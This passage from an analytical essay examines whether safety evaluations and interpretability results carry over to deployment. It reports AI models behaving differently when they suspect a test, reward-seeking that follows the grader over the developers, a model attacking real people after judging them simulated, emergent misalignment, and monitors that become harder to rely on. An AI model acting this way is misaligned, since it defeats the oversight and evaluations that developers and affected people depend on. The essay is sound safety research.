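Developers test a model before release because they want to know how it will behave afterward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, states that developers need to be able to trust that such results carry over to the real world. Internal structure seems to offer a reason for that trust:

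1. In tests, the model's behavior comes from a mechanism that H describes.
2. In deployment, its behavior will come from the same mechanism.
3. A model that follows H does no harm on the inputs it will meet in deployment.
4. Therefore, the model will do no harm in deployment.

Swaps can support premise 1, and researchers can check premise 3 by running H on many cases. Premise 2 is weaker because it assumes that deployment lies in the domain where H holds. We have seen mechanisms change just because a list got longer. Another problem is that recent models may recognize when they are being tested.

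*EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which nine leading models reached an AUC-ROC of up to 0.83, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. In 96% of runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

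A model could consider that it may be in a test without believing it, or believe it and still act as usual. But the figure suggests that little of a tested domain may resemble deployment. Suppose H fails on 2% of the test runs, and the model never considers in ordinary use that it may be in a test. Then only 4% of the test runs resemble deployment in this respect. If all of H's failures are among them, H fails on half of the runs that resemble deployment. Whether the model considers this possibility would be a background variable that hardly varies during testing, like the white page in the equality example.

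There is some evidence that the thought of being tested can change a model's behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment and one added line, picked because it seemed the most telling.

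Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, tools that read the model's internal activity connected its sense of being in a test to a concrete choice it made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in those choices. Premise 2 depends on both. cheema uses "evaluation invariance" for the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Complete invariance would make evaluation awareness harmless to the argument.

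*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

The best reply is that evaluation awareness is itself a variable that researchers can measure and sometimes change. Beam's developer counted how often the model mentioned being in a test and found about the same rate in safety tests as in real traffic, except in one test of resistance to jailbreaks. The developer admits that a model may be aware without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, address that gap with a tool that translates activations into text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was in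 a test but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 result by Hua and co-authors, who changed a model's activations so that it acted more as it would in deployment.

An intervention of this last kind tests premise 2 much more directly than another hundred ordinary tests would. But like any intervention on activations, it may put the model in a state that never occurs in deployment. It also addresses only one background variable, and deployment differs from testing in many other ways that nobody has listed.

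The gap matters less when a model fails a test, because the failure shows that the model has some way of producing the bad behavior. A pass can't rule that out, since the test may not have triggered the behavior. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

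### Two motives behind the same good behavior

Premise 1 can also fail, because two different mechanisms may produce the same behavior on every test. For example, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that a grader scores highly, might teach the model to do what its developers want or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. The two rules lead to the same action wherever the grader rewards what the developers want, much as the outline and color networks agreed as long as each outline had its own color.

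To separate outline from color we need a red square. Højmark and colleagues needed a case in which the grader and the developers want different things and the model believes it. Stating the conflict in the prompt wouldn't do, since a capable model may suspect a trap and act on what it thinks the evaluator hopes to see. They therefore changed the model's beliefs through training:

1. Make two copies of the same model.
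2. Train one on invented documents which imply that the grader rewards finishing the task, while the leadership of OpenAI prefers honesty.
3. Train the other on matching documents that reverse the two preferences.
4. Give both copies a task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
5. Compare how often each copy breaks the promise.

If the model ignores the grader, its belief about the grader should make no difference. The researchers applied the method to two checkpoints (saved versions) from one OpenAI o3 training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Each figure is the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

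| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues also taught the models about different authorities' harmless coding-style preferences, such as for-loops or list comprehensions, and measured whose preferences the models followed across 14 coding evaluations. During training, the grader's preferences gained influence relative to those of users or developers. When the documents described conflicting preferences of two authorities other than the grader, their relative influence changed comparatively little. So the trend doesn't simply reflect a growing readiness to believe documents.

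Like an interchange intervention, the design changes one variable (the model's belief about the grader) and observes whether the output changes accordingly. But it makes this change through further training, which alters much else. On the early checkpoint, training on either set of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, probably because both sets contain a lot about honesty. Comparing the two copies removes the effects they share, but not an effect that only one set of documents has.

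Højmark and colleagues say that their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification, because both follow the grader whenever oversight is present. Two models could therefore share the H "do what the grader rewards" on every run of this experiment and still behave differently where no grader has any influence. The researchers also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, so premise 2 would still need defending even if a model scored low.

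### From one model to another

Most close studies of misbehavior use small open models, or models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, which they call model organisms. The results are useful for safety only if they tell us something about other models, such as a larger one, a successor, or a commercial system that picked up the same fault by accident. The argument has this form:

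1. In model A, a certain internal structure produces the misbehavior.
2. If model B misbehaves in the same way, it does so through the same structure.
3. Therefore, a detector or a correction built on A will work on B.

Kim's argument about jade threatens Premise 2. The best support for the premise comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and co-authors discovered the effect in 2025 by training models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. When the training data presented the same code as material for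 a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

Anna Soligo and co-authors asked in 2025 whether models that become misaligned through different data do so in the same way internally. For each model, they took the average activations on misaligned answers and subtracted the average on aligned ones:

v = mean(h on misaligned answers) − mean(h on aligned answers).

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) removed a direction v from a state h by subtracting the part of h that lies along v. This gives h − (h · v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. A direction from one model also suppressed misbehavior in models trained on other data. The directions from different models had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions,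 the width of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Activations aren't random, so a comparison with real data is fairer. Nadaf reports a similarity of 0.90 between separately trained model organisms, against 0.11 for such a comparison.

Sharing a direction isn't the same as sharing the parts that write to it. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for those parts in three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they had trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far the head moved the original model's state toward that copy's misaligned direction. Three heads made the top five in all three copies. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output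 of the same heads in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, although a good deal of misalignment remains in the medical model. Haseeb and Tahir also copied the output of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another. This is close to the test suggested earlier for two networks that seem to share an algorithm, and it needs no fitted translation, because all three models began as the same model. They scored it by

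recovery = (S_donor − S_original) / (S_own − S_original),

where S is the model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one, and the subscript says whose heads are in place. The financial model's preference averaged 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's, and −0.037 with the medical model's. The medical heads therefore restored a little under 60% of the effect. Across all six pairings, the average recovery ran from 0.59 to 1.19. This is good evidence for a partly interchangeable mechanism, but it rests on nine prompts and on fixed answers that the medical model had written.

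Nadaf's results suggest why the models converge. He ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. Four unrelated subjects, one of them code, produced largely overlapping sets of directions. The overlap was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random sets, and it existed before the model was trained on bad advice. Removing these directions throughout that training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the original directions to the model without that training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) likewise finds that later training reuses functions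 that individual neurons already had.

If that explanation is right, it supports premise 2 for models with a common ancestor and weakens it for models without one. The copies would agree because they inherited the same directions, just as subliminal learning works best between models with closely matched weights. Results from three versions of one Qwen model would then be weak evidence about a model that another company trained from scratch.

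Even a common ancestor isn't always enough. Li, Dai and colleagues, working with Qwen and Olmo models of 32 billion parameters, extended the comparison by rewriting some of the training data as code without changing its content. For example, a question about the model's taste in music became a request for a function that returns that taste.

| Base model | One copy trained on | Another copy trained on | Average similarity of directions |
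|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | The same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Odd aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

A correction learned on one model can make a related model more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model more than tripled it, to 15.28%.

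These results don't necessarily contradict Nadaf's finding that code shares the common set of directions. His set has several dimensions, and two models can move along different directions inside it. In that case, knowing that both models use the subspace would be of little help in choosing one direction to remove.

A different regularity did hold across models. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far each test prompt lay from the bad training data in the original model's activations. Prompts nearer to that data drew more harmful answers from the trained model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families. They averaged over groups of prompts and used the best layer for each model, and both choices make the correlation look stronger, although the pattern appeared at many layers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training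 Methods* (2026) gives related evidence that misalignment spread quite evenly from one subject to another but less evenly from one task to another. For example, a model trained to be a bad tutor was worst when tutoring. A relation between training data and behavior carries over between models here, and we can use it without assuming that any direction or head is the same.

This suggests the best defense of the second argument, which is that researchers don't need the finding to transfer if the method does. In Olmo, the method for finding a direction worked on the medical model even though the insecure-code model's direction did not. Højmark and colleagues similarly checked their test on model organisms with known motives before relying on it for o3. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted an average of 86 points toward the grader's preference, compared with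 33 for the unmodified model. The test then detected a tendency in o3 that nobody had deliberately trained.

It is hard to see a safe way to avoid repeating a method on each new model, even though repetition takes more work and some methods need examples of misbehavior that a well-behaved commercial model may not produce. Even closely related models can differ. The early and late checkpoints of o3 come from one training run, yet the late one was far more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are successive releases from one developer, and only the newer one responded much to being told about the benchmark.

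### Pointing a system at a human concept

The most ambitious argument compares AI systems with people. John Wentworth, one of the two authors of the natural latents theorem, set out its basis in 2021 as the natural abstraction hypothesis. In 2022 he described how developers might use it, in a proposal he called retargeting the search. Put together, the steps are roughly these:

1. Far away from most physical systems, only a small summary of their details makes any difference. The temperature of a gas matters across the room, and the position of each molecule doesn't.
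2. Many kinds of learner, including artificial ones, find and use the same summaries.
3. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
4. If an AI system plans by means of a general search process, developers can locate a suitable concept inside it, such as human values, and make that concept the target of the search.
5. A system that pursues its own version of the concept will do what people want, even in situations unlike any in training.

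The first three claims make up Wentworth's hypothesis that people and machines share an abstraction. If they're true, much of the work of specifying what we want is already done, because the system will have learned the concept for its own tasks.

Critics have disputed different steps of this argument. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, said he expected an AI's thoughts to be thoroughly alien rather than built from the concepts people use. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner were more sympathetic in a 2023 review, but they found that the theorems available at the time did not establish the main claims and that few experiments had been done. The natural latents theorem now gives exact conditions under which one agent's concept determines another's on shared data, but it doesn't show that human values, harm or honesty meet those conditions.

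Emergent misalignment provides a little evidence on both sides. A model that distinguishes reckless from cautious speakers in much the same way across medicine, sport, finance and code has something like a general human concept. But Li, Dai and colleagues argue against describing emergently misaligned models as having acquired an evil persona. They compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models instructed to be evil. Both versions gave harmful answers. In the trained models, harm fell steadily with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. In the instructed models, the average was −0.08, ranging from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another. "Evil" describes both conditions well enough for someone reading a few answers, but predicting which prompts would produce the worst answers requires knowing whether the model was trained or instructed.

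Even if the first three steps are right, step 4 is still doubtful, because a system that has one human concept will have many. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. "The coin" and "the right-hand end" are equally natural concepts, and the reward was consistent with both. Similarly, the o3 checkpoints evidently represented both what OpenAI's leadership wanted and what the grader rewarded, since their behavior could follow either, so sharing our concepts did not determine which one they would act on.

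In the coin example, developers can add levels where the coin is somewhere else. Højmark and colleagues think this remedy may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader earns full reward on the new examples too. In that case, training on rewards offers no input equivalent to the red square. Wentworth's proposal has an advantage over ordinary training here, because it locates the concept inside the system instead of pointing at it through rewards. This is the best reply to the objection, but it replaces the problem of choosing rewards with the problem of verifying an alignment map. Parasite features show how a convincing search can find a variable the model doesn't use. Also, nobody has yet shown that a large language model contains a single search process that developers could redirect.

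Step 5 raises a difficulty even if developers find the right concept. Two versions of a concept can agree on almost every ordinary case and differ on rare ones, as the two networks that judged coins by different cutoffs did. Suppose a system compares 10,000 plans, and its idea of a good outcome matches ours on all but ten, which it rates above all the others. A plan picked at random would have a one in a thousand chance of being one of those ten, but the system picks the highest-rated plan, so it is certain to choose one of them. The more plans a system can consider, the more its choices depend on the cases where its concept differs from ours.

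A defender can reply that we should therefore choose concepts with few borderline cases and limit how hard the system searches. Both would help, but they replace the claim that pointing a system at a human concept is enough with the weaker claim that safety depends partly on the shared concept and partly on restricting the system.

### Using an imperfect abstraction as a check

Each of these arguments uses an abstraction to make a prediction about inputs, models or plans that nobody has examined. An abstraction can be useful for safety without supporting such predictions. A monitor that reads the model's internal state while the model handles a request can work even if the request is outside the tested domain, as long as the monitor reacts when something is wrong. Counterfactual simulation is this kind of check, since it tests whether the answer to a particular lira prompt came from the known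 variables.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in this direction. It used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, shifting its focus from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

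One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers now rely heavily on monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, these monitors may catch less, so checks on internal activations become more urgent. Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on tools for translating activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Related work also supports a modest role for activation monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations and detect cheating on tasks as it happens. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons, with no training, generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a trained classifier.

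Another of Lindsey's reasons concerns past incidents, including AI systems attacking real people and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted. This use requires the least of an abstraction because it concerns one known run. Investigators can repeat the run, swap the state they suspect and see whether the action changes. An explanation that holds for that run and a few variations may be enough to identify the cause, even if it would describe the model poorly in general.

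A run-time monitor still extrapolates, because its designers fitted it to a set of examples and the state it reads may represent something different on an unfamiliar input. One such monitor, the correctness probe, worked on dollar prompts but not on lira prompts. So an internal check is best used with other safeguards, such as ordinary tests, a review of the model's actions and limits on what the model can do without permission.

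The benefit of using several checks depends on whether they miss the same harmful actions. If an internal monitor and a reviewer of the model's actions each miss 20% of harmful actions, and their misses are unrelated, 4% get past both. If they miss the same actions, the figure stays at 20%. As with two networks, equal scores don't show whether the misses overlap, so developers have to run both checks on the same harmful actions and count the ones that neither catches. For now, many of the harmful actions available for this test come from model organisms, so the result will hold for a commercial model only as far as its misbehavior resembles theirs.
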